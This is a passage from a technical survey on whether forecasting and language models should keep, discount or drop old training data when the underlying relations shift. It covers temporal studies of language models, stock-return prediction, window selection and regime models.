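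They also measured the equivalent size, using posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit from 2006 to 2018. They divided the text by date, mostly into months, and trained small versions of the language model GPT-2, with 45 million parameters, on samples of 1.25 to 40 million words from each period. They then measured each model's loss on every other period and used curves fitted to the results for different sample sizes to estimate how much current text would give the same loss. Training on 100 MB of text that was about seven years old gave the same loss as training on 50 MB of current text.

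This measurement is old, used very small models, and was imprecise even then. Where old text is still nearly as good as new, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in equivalent size, and some of the later models were estimated to be worth more than the 100 MB they were trained on. The theory also predicts that larger datasets lose a larger fraction of their value, so the figure of one half applies to 100 MB, not to the far larger collections that train current models.

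Data lost value at very different rates depending on the subject. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021) fitted exponential curves to the value of 100 MB of text from individual Reddit forums. The half-life was 8.2 years for Reddit as a whole, 4.6 for politics, 3.0 for world news and more than 100 for history. Some changes were more sudden than the smooth curves suggest. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value around 2015 and was worth least in February 2016, as the American presidential primaries began, which looks more like a change of regime in the data than steady aging.

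### Newer measurements on web text

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, repeated the basic comparison with larger models and data up to 2025. They trained models with 411 million parameters, each on about 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a single year of web text, and tested them on every year. They subtracted from each loss the loss of the model trained on the test year, so that years with harder text did not distort the result. In all three text collections, this excess loss grew steadily with the gap between training and test year. It was also larger when models were trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one, as in forecasting, than the other way around.

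All these models received the same amount of text, so a shortage of data in some years cannot explain the pattern. Changes in how people write do not fully explain it either. The sharpest yearly shift in the mix of subjects came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more websites. The cause makes no difference to a model, but it affects how likely similar shifts are in future. Thomas and colleagues did not convert their losses into equivalent amounts of current text, so there is no newer figure to compare directly with the seven years.

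They did compare training on all years up to a cutoff with training on only the last five. The five-year models usually predicted the next year's web text and biomedical abstracts better, but neither choice had a clear advantage for scientific preprints. The amount of training text was again fixed, so including older text meant including less recent text. The experiment therefore shows that recent text is often more useful per token, but not that adding old text to all the available recent text does harm.

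Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, come closer to the choice developers face when they update a model. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on web text from May 2013 and then updated them with each of the next 113 releases of Common Crawl, up to July 2024. Some models saw only the new text at each step, while others also saw a sample of older text, a practice called replay. The training budget for each step was also fixed. Without replay, the models became much worse at predicting older web pages. When replay gave every past month the same share as the current one, the models fitted the current month considerably less well.

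On specialized material, replay helped with mathematics questions and the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library, but hurt on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and the documentation of PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. The benefit on general web pages was largely on pages from earlier years, which matter for a model used to answer questions about the past but not for one used only to predict next month's text. The gains on mathematics and NumPy are better evidence that old data can help with current tasks in fields where the relation between question and answer has hardly changed.

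## The case for keeping all the history

An analyst who accepts that the relation between inputs and outcome keeps changing can still have good reasons to fit a model to all the data. The simplest is that old regimes may return.

In the two-regime example, an analyst who discards the early data will use the late slope of 0.10 to forecast, while one who pools both regimes will use 0.42. Discarding explains 0.10 more of the variance if the next regime resembles the late one (0.01 against −0.09), but 0.61 less if it resembles the early one (0.36 against 0.97). Pooling therefore does better on average if the early regime has more than a one in seven chance of returning.

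The same reasoning applies to any number of regimes. Suppose the next period's regime is drawn at random from those in the record, each with probability equal to its share of the record. Then, apart from sampling error, any slope's expected squared error in the next period equals its average squared error over the record. Least squares minimizes that average, so no other single slope does better in expectation. A longer record with more regimes also brings the pooled slope closer to the long-run average.

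The case for keeping all the history depends, however, on how likely the early regime is to return. If that chance is exactly one in seven, slopes of 0.10 and 0.42 both give an expected explained variance of 0.060, while a slope of 0.26 would give 0.097. Some regimes may also never return. Recessions recur, but Capponi and colleagues note that the returns to predictors decline once they become widely known. A pattern that traders have competed away may well have less than a one-in-seven chance of coming back.

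### Regimes that leave a mark in the inputs

The slope of 0.42 is a compromise, needed only because the model cannot distinguish the regimes. The inputs often contain the information needed to do so. In the example, the input variance is 4 in the early regime and 1 in the late one, so the average of the last 50 squared inputs is a good indicator of the regime. If the inputs are normally distributed, a cutoff at 2 misclassifies about one early observation in a thousand and even fewer late ones. A model with one slope above the cutoff and another below it would recover 0.5 and 0.1 almost exactly from the pooled record. Its average explained variance would be 0.505, against 0.441 for the single slope.

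Even a curve in the single input would capture part of this. An input of 4 almost certainly comes from the early regime, so the best forecast uses a slope close to 0.5. An input of 0.5 is more likely to come from the late regime, so the best slope is about 0.24.

Once the model is also given the input's recent volatility, the apparent concept shift becomes covariate shift. The outcome depends on the input and its recent volatility in the same way throughout the record, and only the mix of volatility readings changes. Whether a change counts as concept shift therefore depends partly on the model's inputs. Discarding old data would rule out this solution, because a window covering only the late regime would contain almost no high volatility readings to learn from.

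The solution fails if volatility stops indicating which regime applies. Suppose a later period has an input variance of 4 but a slope of 0.1. The flexible model would apply the slope of 0.5 and score −0.60, while the single pooled slope would score −0.37. A long record can't rule this out if it contains few regimes. With only two, any variable that differed between them, such as the level of interest rates, separates them as well as volatility does. More observations from each regime wouldn't show which of these variables will still separate regimes in the future.

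### Events too rare for a short window

Long records also contain events that short ones miss. An event with a 5% chance of occurring each year is absent from 60% of ten-year windows but from only 5% of sixty-year windows. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) tested forecasts of the US stock market on data from 1930 to 2020. That period contained 15 recessions, or about one every six years, but a model trained only on the years 2010 to 2019 would have had none in its training data.

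The evidence on whether models make good use of past crises is mixed. Capponi and colleagues forecast the returns of 17 US industries through three recessions. In 2001, the best of their long training windows explained 11.7% of the variation in returns, measured against a forecast of zero, and in 2008 it explained 3.9%. Both figures were close to the best result of any method they tried. But in the 1990 recession, the medium and long windows did worse than a forecast of zero, while the shortest window explained 0.9%. Quantpedia's *Impact of Business Cycles on Machine Learning Predictions* summarizes a study in which stock-return models did worse in five of seven recessions than in expansions, and adding recession data to the training set had mixed success.

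One reason may be that crises differ from each other, and each counts as little more than one regime, no matter how many trading days it lasts.

### Very large models of the stock market

If a flexible model can learn to recognize regimes, the analyst still has to decide how flexible to make it. Kelly and colleagues argue for the largest model the analyst can compute. They assume that next month's return is a fixed but unknown function of some known predictors, plus noise. To approximate the function, they generate P new features from the predictors and fit a linear model to T months of data.

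When P approaches T, the estimated coefficients become very unstable and the forecasts fail, as the standard theory of overfitting predicts. Once P exceeds T, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and the method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Adding features creates more exact fits to choose from, so the chosen coefficients shrink and the forecasts become steadier. Kelly and colleagues prove that, with the right amount of additional shrinkage, expected forecast accuracy and trading performance keep rising with P. The proof assumes that the true coefficients never change.

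In their main experiment, they forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 standard predictors, such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation and last month's return. They turned these into as many as 12,000 random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the predictors. Each month they refitted the model on the latest 12, 60 or 120 months and invested in proportion to its forecast. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of random features and averaged the results.

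The table compares the 12,000-feature model with a linear model of the 15 original predictors, using the same heavy shrinkage for both. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. The information ratio is a similar measure for the part of the return that does not come from holding the market.

| Training window | Model | Explained variance | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
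|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 predictors | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 12,000 features | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months | 15 predictors | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months | 12,000 features | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 months | 15 predictors | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | 12,000 features | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The large model explained more variance than the small model with every window, but its Sharpe ratio was no better overall. A strategy can be profitable even if its forecasts are far too large and its explained variance is negative, as with the cumulative gain in the euro-dollar example. With 12-month windows, the large model also had a worst monthly loss half the size of the small model's, and it cut its stock holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions.

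This work supports flexible models, but it doesn't test keeping all the history, because its longest window covers only ten years. Kelly and colleagues chose the 12-month window partly to save computation and partly to show that large models work in small samples. In the table, lengthening the window to ten years slightly lowers the large model's Sharpe ratio.

### What a model can learn from twelve months

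Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the large model learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data. When there are more features than observations, the forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window, and the weights depend mainly on how similar each month's predictors are to today's. For the random features used here, the similarity between two months is roughly exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their predictors. If d² from today is 0.1 for last month and 0.6 for a month half a year ago, their similarities to today are about 0.82 and 0.30.

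Most of the 15 predictors move slowly, so within a 12-month window the latest months are nearly always the most similar to the present. The forecast therefore amounts to momentum, a bet that recent returns will continue. When the predictors become more volatile, the distances grow and the scores fall. Doubling both values of d² lowers the scores to 0.67 and 0.09. The strategy therefore also bets less in turbulent times, which could explain why it sold stocks before recessions.

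Nagel built a similar strategy by hand. Its weights decline linearly over the past 12 months, and its bets shrink as the predictors' variance rises. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, against 0.26 for the 12,000-feature model without explicit shrinkage. Controlling for the simple rule removed about two-thirds of the large model's abnormal return, and the rest was not statistically significant.

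In another test, Nagel added an artificial series to the market's returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses, and losses by gains. A model that learned from the data should have bet against momentum or stopped betting. The large model continued to bet on momentum, and its information ratio was −0.19. The artificial series had a standard deviation of 10% a month, which makes learning harder, but that difficulty would explain a lack of profit better than a persistent bet in the wrong direction.

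Nagel also flipped the signs of the predictors' monthly shocks at random. This destroys much of the predictors' information about returns but preserves their slow movement and changing volatility. The information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. Nagel concedes that volatility itself might predict returns, so this test may not remove all useful information.

Finally, Nagel calculated how well such a model could do if it contained exactly the right features. With 12 observations, 12,000 coefficients and the noise level from the original theory, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02. Even without noise it would be only 0.10, because 12 observations reveal the coefficients in only 12 of 12,000 directions.

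Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the ratio of features to observations, from effective complexity. This distinction is relevant to a criticism by Daniel Buncic, who found that the benefit of more features disappears if one averages the forecasts from different random draws before scoring them. As Nagel reports, Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models is in effect a complex model.

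They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones, and the strategy no longer worked. Nagel objects that these predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the strategy's volatility timing. The strategy should therefore fail this test if the momentum explanation is right. Nagel's version of the test kept the changing volatility, so it distinguishes better between the two explanations.

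The disagreement continues. In their October 2025 slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues still advise using as many features as possible, and they report the same pattern for international stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. For exchange rates, *Virtue or Mirage?* compares models of this type with linear regression and a random walk, and finds only modest gains in particular settings.

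Nagel's criticism does not count against long histories. With decades of data, the same method would find earlier months that resembled the present and average the returns that followed, which is how a flexible model could recognize a returning regime. In related work that uses random features to form portfolios of many individual stocks, training on 360 months gave much higher Sharpe ratios than training on 12, which Nagel takes as a sign that the 360-month model had learned real patterns. Nagel also accepts that large models will often beat small ones that omit relevant predictors. But the 60-month and 120-month versions of the market strategy were also mechanical momentum, and Nagel concludes that learning to predict the stock market takes decades of data, if it is possible at all.

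### Large models with drifting coefficients

A longer window exposes a large model to changes in the true coefficients. Kelly and Malamud, quoted by Capponi and colleagues, acknowledge that financial data are probably non-stationary and that making models robust to breaks needs further work. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025) extend the theory to changing coefficients in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*. "Posterior drift" is another name for concept shift.

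Suppose a model has p uncorrelated inputs, each with a variance of 1, and n training observations, and let c = p/n. The true coefficients are b_old during training and b_new afterward. If the model sees all the relevant inputs and uses no explicit shrinkage, then for large p and n its excess error, beyond the noise variance σ², is approximately

- for c < 1: σ²c/(1 − c) + ‖b_new − b_old‖²
- for c > 1: σ²/(c − 1) + ‖b_new − b_old‖²/c + (1 − 1/c)‖b_new‖²

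Here ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. When observations far outnumber inputs, c is close to zero, so the estimation error is negligible but all the error from drift remains, as in the earlier examples.

Drift adds less to the error when inputs outnumber observations. At c = 50, only 2% of its squared size enters the error. But the last term is then 98% of ‖b_new‖², which is the error of always forecasting zero. Drift does little harm to a very large model without shrinkage mainly because the model has learned so little. By the formula, such a model beats a forecast of zero only if ‖b_new‖² exceeds the squared drift plus σ²c/(c − 1). Even without drift, the signal's variance would have to exceed the noise variance, but predictors rarely explain more than 5% of the variance of returns.

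Explicit shrinkage makes the requirement less severe. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) derives the signal-to-noise ratio that random-feature models with ridge shrinkage need to beat a forecast of zero. Drift always raises this ratio, but enough shrinkage lets the model reach it in many cases, though not when the signal is spread evenly over all directions. If the signal weakens after training, adding features increases the distortion, whereas earlier work found that more features can help under covariate shift. It is therefore important to give a large model inputs that identify the regime, because without them it is exposed to the more damaging kind of shift.

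For trading, Coqueret and Laguerre find that the expected profit is proportional to the inner product of the old and new coefficients, which is calculated by multiplying the old and new coefficients for each input and adding the results. If the coefficients change from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.1, −0.3), the inner product is zero, so the old model would earn nothing on average, although the new relation is just as strong as the old one. If the inner product is negative, the model loses money on average.

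They then applied the method of Kelly and colleagues, with 600 features and 12-month windows, to separate 15-year periods. With mild shrinkage, the average monthly return was 7.24% in 2005–2019 but only 0.52% in 1975–1989. Returns as large as 7.24% a month reflect heavy borrowing. Over the full sample, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was at most 0.3, compared with 0.44 for holding the market.

Coqueret and Laguerre attribute the uneven returns to drift, but chance could also have produced them. Their full-sample return of about 3% a month and a Sharpe ratio of 0.3 imply an annual volatility of about 120%. At that volatility, the average monthly return over 15 years has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The best and worst of six such periods would typically differ by 6.5 points through chance alone, and the two periods above differ by 6.7.

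Their direct evidence for changing coefficients has a similar weakness. They regressed returns on the predictors in rolling 15-year windows and searched the estimates for breaks. They found the clearest break in December 1982 and others around November 1963 and January 2002. Successive windows share 179 of their 180 months, so the estimates would drift slowly and could appear to break even if the true coefficients were constant.

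The uneven returns still matter to anyone who has to choose a model in advance. The method has a setting that controls how sharply the forecast can respond to changes in the predictors. With mild shrinkage, choosing the best setting for each period in hindsight gave an average return of 13.1% a month, while choosing the setting that had worked best over the previous 15 years gave 6.5%. With strong shrinkage, choosing by the previous 15 years gave 5.8%, slightly less than the 6.4% from a linear model of the original predictors.

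### Pretraining on many years and many series

Language models are the largest example of pooling, since one set of parameters is fitted to text from many years. Text contains many clues to when it was written, which fits the argument about recognizing regimes, and the models that Zhao and Zhu trained on shuffled years did use dates. But the date does not show what has changed since training ended. The value of old text therefore depends on how fast the subject changes, as tests by Thomas and colleagues and by Li and colleagues found.

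Old data may also help a model learn how much relations usually vary. Forecasting models pretrained on many unrelated series can learn this from their training data. Given the recent values of a series it has never seen, such a model can infer which relation holds now and predict how the series will continue.

The earlier example with random regime slopes shows how much old data could help. The slopes have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise variance is 1. Using the long-run mean slope, learned from an unlimited number of old regimes, gives an expected explained variance of 0.01 in a new regime. Using a slope estimated from 25 observations of the new regime alone gives the same result. Averaging the two slopes raises the figure to 0.03, out of a possible 0.05. The old data help even though no old regime has the same slope as the new one, because they show which slopes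 are plausible.

Learning this requires many regimes, which is a reason to pretrain on unrelated series. But series from other fields may vary differently. If the slopes in the training series had a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.2, the model would give almost full weight to the 25 new observations, and the expected explained variance would be only 0.013.

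## The case for discounting or dropping old data

Suppose the late regime in the two-regime example has just begun, so the analyst has all 300,000 early observations (slope 0.5) but only m late ones (slope 0.1, with input and noise variances of 1). While m is small, the pooled slope stays close to 0.5, so its excess error in the late regime is about (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. Fitting the late observations alone gives an excess error of about 1/m. Always predicting the average gives an excess error of 0.01, the variance that the true slope would explain.

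A fit to the late data alone therefore beats the pooled fit after about ten observations, but it needs about a hundred to beat the constant forecast. Between those two points, dropping the old data is better than keeping them, but the constant forecast is better than either fit.

A weighted average of the old and late slopes can improve on both fits. If the analyst gives the old slope weight w and the late slope weight 1 − w, the excess error is 0.16w² + (1 − w)²/m. This is smallest at w = 6.25/(6.25 + m), where it equals 1/(m + 6.25). The 300,000 early observations then reduce the error only as much as about six more late ones would. Such a steep discount is hardly different from dropping the early data, and the analyst can calculate it only by knowing how far the slope moved.

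### Windows and decay

Forecasters used to respond to a break by estimating their models only on data from after it. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) showed that this is often not the best choice. Each observation from before the break adds bias, because it follows the old relation, but it usually also reduces the variance of the estimate.

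They derived the exact balance for a single normally distributed input with mean zero and variance ω². The slope changes from b₁ to b₂, the noise variance is σ², and the window contains v₁ observations from before the break and v₂ from after it, or v in total. The expected squared forecast error is

σ² + ω²(b₁ − b₂)² · v₁(v₁ + 2)/(v(v + 2)) + σ²/(v − 2)

The middle term is the squared bias and the last is the estimation error. Suppose the slope fell from 0.3 to 0.1 fifty observations ago, and both variances are 1. Using only the fifty observations since the break gives an excess error of 0.0208. The best window also includes the last 18 observations before the break and lowers the error to 0.0182, while a very long window raises it to almost 0.04. If the slope had fallen from 0.5 instead, the best window would include only three observations from before the break.

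Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that old data help most when the break is small, the signal is weak relative to the noise, and few observations have arrived since the break. Old data also help more if the noise increased at the break, because the older observations are then less noisy.

An analyst who doesn't know when the relation changed can use a rolling window, which keeps a fixed number of the most recent observations, or exponential decay, which multiplies an observation's weight by a constant slightly below 1 for each step back in time. Decay suits gradual change better. Suppose the slope takes a small random step with variance q after each observation. A rolling window of k observations has an excess error of about 1/k + qk/3. If the decay constant is 1 − a, the excess error is about a/2 + q/(2a). With q = 0.0001, the best rolling window has 173 observations and an excess error of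 0.0115. The best decay halves the weights every 69 observations and has an excess error of 0.0100.

*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) cites a similar result, in which frequent small changes lead to roughly exponential weights. After one large break, a rolling window has an advantage because it eventually drops all the data from before the break, while exponential weights always keep a little.

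Both methods have a fixed memory, which limits their accuracy once the relation stops changing. In the late regime of the example, the excess error of a rolling window of 100 observations would stay at about 0.01, so the window would never beat the constant forecast, however long the regime lasted.

Pesaran and Timmermann tested several ways of choosing the window on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. If no break occurred, using all the data was best, but the alternatives were at most 2 or 3% worse. After a large break in the coefficients, estimating the date of the break first worked well. After a small one, averaging the forecasts from many windows without dating the break was often better. They also tried to calculate the ideal amount of old data to include from the estimated size of the break. This usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break,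 because the estimates of its size and date were too imprecise. When only the noise variance changed, using all the data generally gave the best forecasts.

### Weights based on a model of the shifts

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, by Jeong, Johari and colleagues, derives the weights from assumptions about how distributions change. Their method, RIDER, chooses the model that minimizes

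β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + … + β_K L_K

where L_k is the average loss on the data from k periods ago. The weights β are never negative and add up to 1.

In their theory, each period's distribution is a random distortion of one common distribution. Imagine dividing all possible observations into many small cells. In each period, a random factor W multiplies the probability of each cell, and a cell's factors in neighboring periods may be correlated. For large samples, the expected excess error in the next period is then proportional to

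E[(W_next − β₁W₁ − … − β_K W_K)²] + β₁²r₁ + … + β_K²r_K

The first part measures how poorly the weighted mixture of past periods matches the next one. The rest is sampling noise, where r_k is inversely proportional to the number of observations in period k. Concentrating the weights on periods similar to the next one reduces the mismatch but leaves more noise than spreading them evenly.

Suppose there are two past periods of equal size, and W has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between neighboring periods and 0.64 between periods two steps apart. With unlimited data in each period, the later period should get 90% of the weight. If sampling noise is as large as the random shifts (r = 1), its share drops to 57%, and it approaches 50% as the noise grows.

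The usual ways of treating old data are special cases of the best weighting. If sampling noise dominates, the best weights are proportional to each period's number of observations, which is pooled training. If the shifts dominate and each period's factors depend directly only on those of the period before, with correlation φ, the latest period gets an extra share of φ and all periods split the remaining 1 − φ equally. When φ is close to 1, this is nearly the same as using only the latest data. A slightly more complex pattern of dependence gives weights that decay exponentially with age, plus an equal share for every period.

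The equal share follows from the theory's assumption that distributions keep fluctuating around the same center. A relation that changes permanently would violate this assumption. Jeong and colleagues intend the method for shifts that remain after an analyst has accounted for trends, seasonal patterns and identifiable breaks.

They tested RIDER on classifying gender in American high-school yearbook portraits, with training photographs from before 1970 and test photographs from after. They took networks trained by eleven methods and trained a small new classifier on each network's internal features, using RIDER's weights. Accuracy rose for ten of the eleven networks, including an increase from 80.9% to 84.0% for the one from ordinary pooled training. Some of this gain may come from the new classifier rather than the weights, because the comparison was with the original networks.

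Jeong and colleagues also forecast the volatility of 15 stock indices, updating a linear model every week from 2006 to 2012. RIDER did better than equal weights over the last ten weeks and over longer windows of up to 18 months, but no better than ordinary exponential decay. Its fitted weights also looked roughly exponential, but this is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the researchers required the weights to fall with age and used an exponential curve to cap the largest one.

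Another test used New York taxi rides from the Decembers of 2019, 2020 and 2021 to forecast trip durations in late December 2022. Each year's weight was set by comparing its November travel speeds with those in November 2022. The year 2020 usually got no weight, and 2019 got slightly more than 2021, probably because of the pandemic. A rule based on age alone would have ranked 2020 above 2019. Forecasts using the November-based weights were more accurate than those from pooling the three years or using only 2021. However, all 100 repetitions of the test drew trips from the same months, so they show only that the method worked for one December.

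### A window that adapts

The right window is long in stable times and short after a change. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, let the data determine its length. Their rule extends the window into the past unless this conflicts with more recent data:

1. For each window length k, fit the model to the last k periods.
2. Compare this fit with the one from each shorter window i. Calculate the average loss of both on the last i periods, and subtract the shorter window's loss from the longer window's.
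3. Reject window k if the difference exceeds a threshold for any i. For squared error and similar losses, the threshold is roughly proportional to the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations in the shorter window.
4. Use the longest window that passes every comparison.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives a simple example. An analyst wants to estimate the current mean of a series of 500 observations whose mean changed halfway through, and considers only windows of 250 and 500. If the two halves have averages A₁ and A₂, the difference in step 2 is exactly (A₁ − A₂)²/4. This is also the squared difference between the two windows' estimates, so the rule responds to a change only to the extent that it affects the estimate.

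With a noise variance of 1, the difference averages 0.002 if the mean has not changed, and it exceeds 0.008 about one time in twenty. A threshold of 0.008 would detect a change of 0.4 in the mean about 99% of the time, but a change of 0.1 only a fifth of the time. Missing the smaller change does little harm, because the expected squared error is then 0.0045 using all 500 observations and 0.0040 using only the recent half.

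The delay does more harm after a large change. In the two-regime example, the pooled slope's loss on the last i late observations is about 0.16 + 1/i higher than the loss of a slope fitted to those observations alone. The thresholds also include a logarithm of the record's length, to limit false alarms over many comparisons. If the threshold is log(300,000)/i, or about 12.6/i, the rule rejects the full record only after roughly 70 late observations, although a fit on late data alone is better after about ten.

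Huang and Wang prove that the rule's total excess loss over time is within logarithmic factors of the lowest that any method can guarantee, even if the analyst doesn't know how fast the distribution changes. They also applied the rule to nurse staffing, using records of emergency visits in New York City. Staffing based on data from more than six months earlier cost twice as much as staffing based on the previous week. The adaptive rule cost 64% less than the worst alternative they tried, but only 3% less than the best.

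A single window also has trouble with a steady trend. If the quantity rises every month, any average of past months lags behind, so the rule has to keep the window short and accept more noise. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the series into patterns of different lengths, called wavelets. It shrinks all the patterns toward zero, which removes the small ones as noise, and rebuilds the latest value from the rest. A trend may need only a few such patterns, so older data can help estimate it without pulling the estimate toward old values. In the paper's experiments, more flexible wavelets gave better estimates than earlier window-based methods, but the paper gives no guarantee that wavelets in general will do so.

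### Choosing the model together with the window

Because flexible models need more data, the best window depends on the model. Capponi and colleagues illustrate this with an input x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an outcome of

cₜx + γ sin(2πx) + noise

One observation arrives per period, and the coefficient cₜ moves by η each time. A linear model cannot capture the sine curve, but a kernel model, which can fit many smooth curves, captures both parts.

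Ignoring constants, their error bound for a window of k periods is γ² + 1/k + kη for the linear model and k^(−2/3) + kη for the kernel model, where kη is the error due to drift. Balancing this term against the estimation error gives a best window of order η^(−1/2) for the linear model and η^(−3/5) for the kernel model, or about 100 and 250 periods when η = 0.0001. The resulting errors are of order γ² + η^(1/2) and η^(2/5), so the kernel model is better only if the drift is slow relative to the size of the sine curve, roughly when η is below γ⁵.

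These windows are probably too short for this example, because the bound overstates the harm from small slope changes, which raise the squared error only in proportion to (kη)². Balancing that increase against 1/k gives the linear model a window of order η^(−2/3), or about 460 periods instead of 100. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) obtains the same exponent for estimating a slowly drifting average. The kernel model's window also lengthens, to order η^(−3/4), so the more flexible model still needs a longer history.

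An analyst doesn't know η or γ in practice, so Capponi and colleagues fit many candidate models that differ in type, settings and training window, and choose among them by a tournament. They set aside a fifth of each month's trading days as validation data, which they use only to compare candidates.

Comparing candidates also requires choosing how much past data to use, since a candidate that did well ten years ago may not do well now. The method calculates the difference between two candidates' squared errors on each validation day and averages it over the last ℓ months. For each ℓ, it estimates the statistical uncertainty of that average and adds the largest gap between that average and the average over any shorter period, after allowing for the uncertainty of both. It uses the ℓ with the smallest total and prefers the candidate with the lower error over those months. Han and colleagues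 developed this procedure. Comparing the candidates on the same days also helps because it cancels shocks that affect both equally.

In each round of the tournament, the method picks one candidate at random and compares it with all the other remaining candidates. Those that beat it go on to the next round, and if none do, it wins. The expected number of comparisons grows only linearly with the number of candidates. Capponi and colleagues prove that the winner's error is close to the lowest error bound among the available combinations of model type and training window, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

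### Seventeen industries and three recessions

The recession results for 17 US industries mentioned earlier come from a test of this tournament with 129 predictors and data from September 1987 to November 2016, with forecasts starting in 1990. The candidates were random forests, which average many decision trees, and linear models with various kinds of shrinkage. Their training windows ranged from one month to the whole history.

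An initial comparison of three fixed models shows the effect of the training window more directly. In 1994, 1996 and 2003, among other years, a random forest trained on the latest 64 months beat one trained on the full history in at least half of the industries. During all three recessions, a linear model trained on 64 months beat the random forest trained on the full history in more than half of the industries. The second comparison changes both the model and the window, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

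The main results compare the tournament with simpler ways of choosing among the candidates. The table gives the explained variance relative to a forecast of zero, averaged over the industries.

| Data used to choose the model | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, adaptive | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| Last 32 months | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.6% | −0.1% |
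| Last 128 months | 4.1% | −3.1% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| All history | 4.3% | −3.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Cross-validation, last 36 months | 3.5% | −0.9% | 7.1% | 1.4% |

The first column gives the periods used for validation, not training. Even the "all history" method could select a model trained on a single month, so its good scores in 2001 and 2007–2009 do not show that training on all the data works.

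Over the full period, the tournament explained 4.9% of the variation, compared with 4.3% for the best fixed method. Its largest advantage over the fixed methods came in the 1990 recession, which Capponi and colleagues date from June to October and consider the clearest evidence for adapting. But the data begin in September 1987, so the full history then covered only 33 to 37 months, at most five more than the 32-month window. From July 1990 on, the extra months included the stock market crash of October 1987, which may explain much of the gap between 0.9% and −3.1%. This recession shows how much a few extreme months can distort the choice of a model, but it provides little evidence about data that are decades old.

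In the other two recessions, the tournament beat the best fixed window by only 0.2 percentage points. That window was 128 months in 2001 and the full history in 2007–2009, so the tournament's main benefit was that it didn't require knowing in advance which length would work. All 17 industry portfolios went through the same three recessions, so the evidence is much weaker than the number of portfolios suggests.

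Capponi and colleagues also formed portfolios from the forecasts. When position sizes depended on forecast sizes, the tournament's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the full-history method. When positions depended only on the forecast's sign, the ratios were 0.36 and 0.35. The tournament therefore seems to have improved the size of the forecasts more than their direction. The results assume very low trading costs, about 0.00016% of the amount traded. At 0.04%, the first portfolio's turnover would cost nearly 0.5% a month.

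### When recent data are few and old regimes return

A short window leaves little data to learn from and discards regimes that may come back. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* gives the example of the financial crisis, when short estimation windows did not reflect past turbulence. Pesaran and Timmermann note that if coefficients return to earlier values after several breaks, early data can be more useful than later data.

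Supporters of discounting can reply that a model fitted to a rolling window relearns a returning regime from new data. Whether that is good enough depends on how long relearning takes compared with the length of a regime. Suppose the example's two regimes keep alternating and the analyst uses a rolling window of 300 observations. After each change, in either direction, the outdated observations in the window add a total of about 28 to the squared error before they drop out. Estimation error adds another 1/300 per observation. The pooled slope of 0.42 has an average excess error of 0.064 per observation, whichever regime comes next. The rolling window therefore does better if regimes last longer than about 460 observations, even though every old regime returns.

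Collecting 460 observations takes less than eight hours at one a minute, but about 38 years at one a month. Discounting is much easier to justify for high-frequency data than for monthly or yearly data, where a regime may end before a window contains enough observations for a model to learn it. Discounting is also harder to justify when signals are weak, because differences between regimes then take longer to detect.

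A simpler model can partly make up for a shortage of recent data, so Capponi and colleagues choose the model and training window together. Their method also keeps candidates trained on the full history, so it can switch back to one if that candidate starts to predict well again. They found that short validation windows were not always best in recessions. Crisis data are volatile, so longer validation windows make comparisons between candidates more reliable. They may also include an earlier crisis that resembles the present more than the preceding months do.

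Even an adaptive window must cover an unbroken period ending in the present, so it can include a similar crisis from ten years ago only by including all the dissimilar years in between. The weights for the taxi data avoided this problem because they were based directly on each year's similarity to the present, which made it possible to use 2019 and skip 2020. This worked because November's trips were a good guide to December's, but an analyst forecasting the first weeks of a new crisis has no recent data that indicates what those weeks will be like.

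## The case for modeling the regimes

A regime model can draw on a similar period from long ago without also fitting the years in between. It keeps the whole record but gives each regime its own coefficients, and it uses recent observations to infer which coefficients apply now. The volatility cutoff in the two-regime example was a simple version of this.

### The Markov-switching model

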